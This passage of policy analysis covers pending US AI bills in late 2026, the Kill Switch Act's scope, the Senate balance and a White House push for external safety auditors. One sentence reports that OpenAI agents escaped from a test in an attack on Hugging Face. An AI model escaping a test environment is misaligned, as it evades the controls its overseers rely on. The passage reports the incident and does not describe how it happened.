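The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its sponsors cited as a reason for the bill. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. In that attack, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then have 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will usually need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and many more to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump still prefers "self-policing". But the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external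 safety auditors by 31 December.
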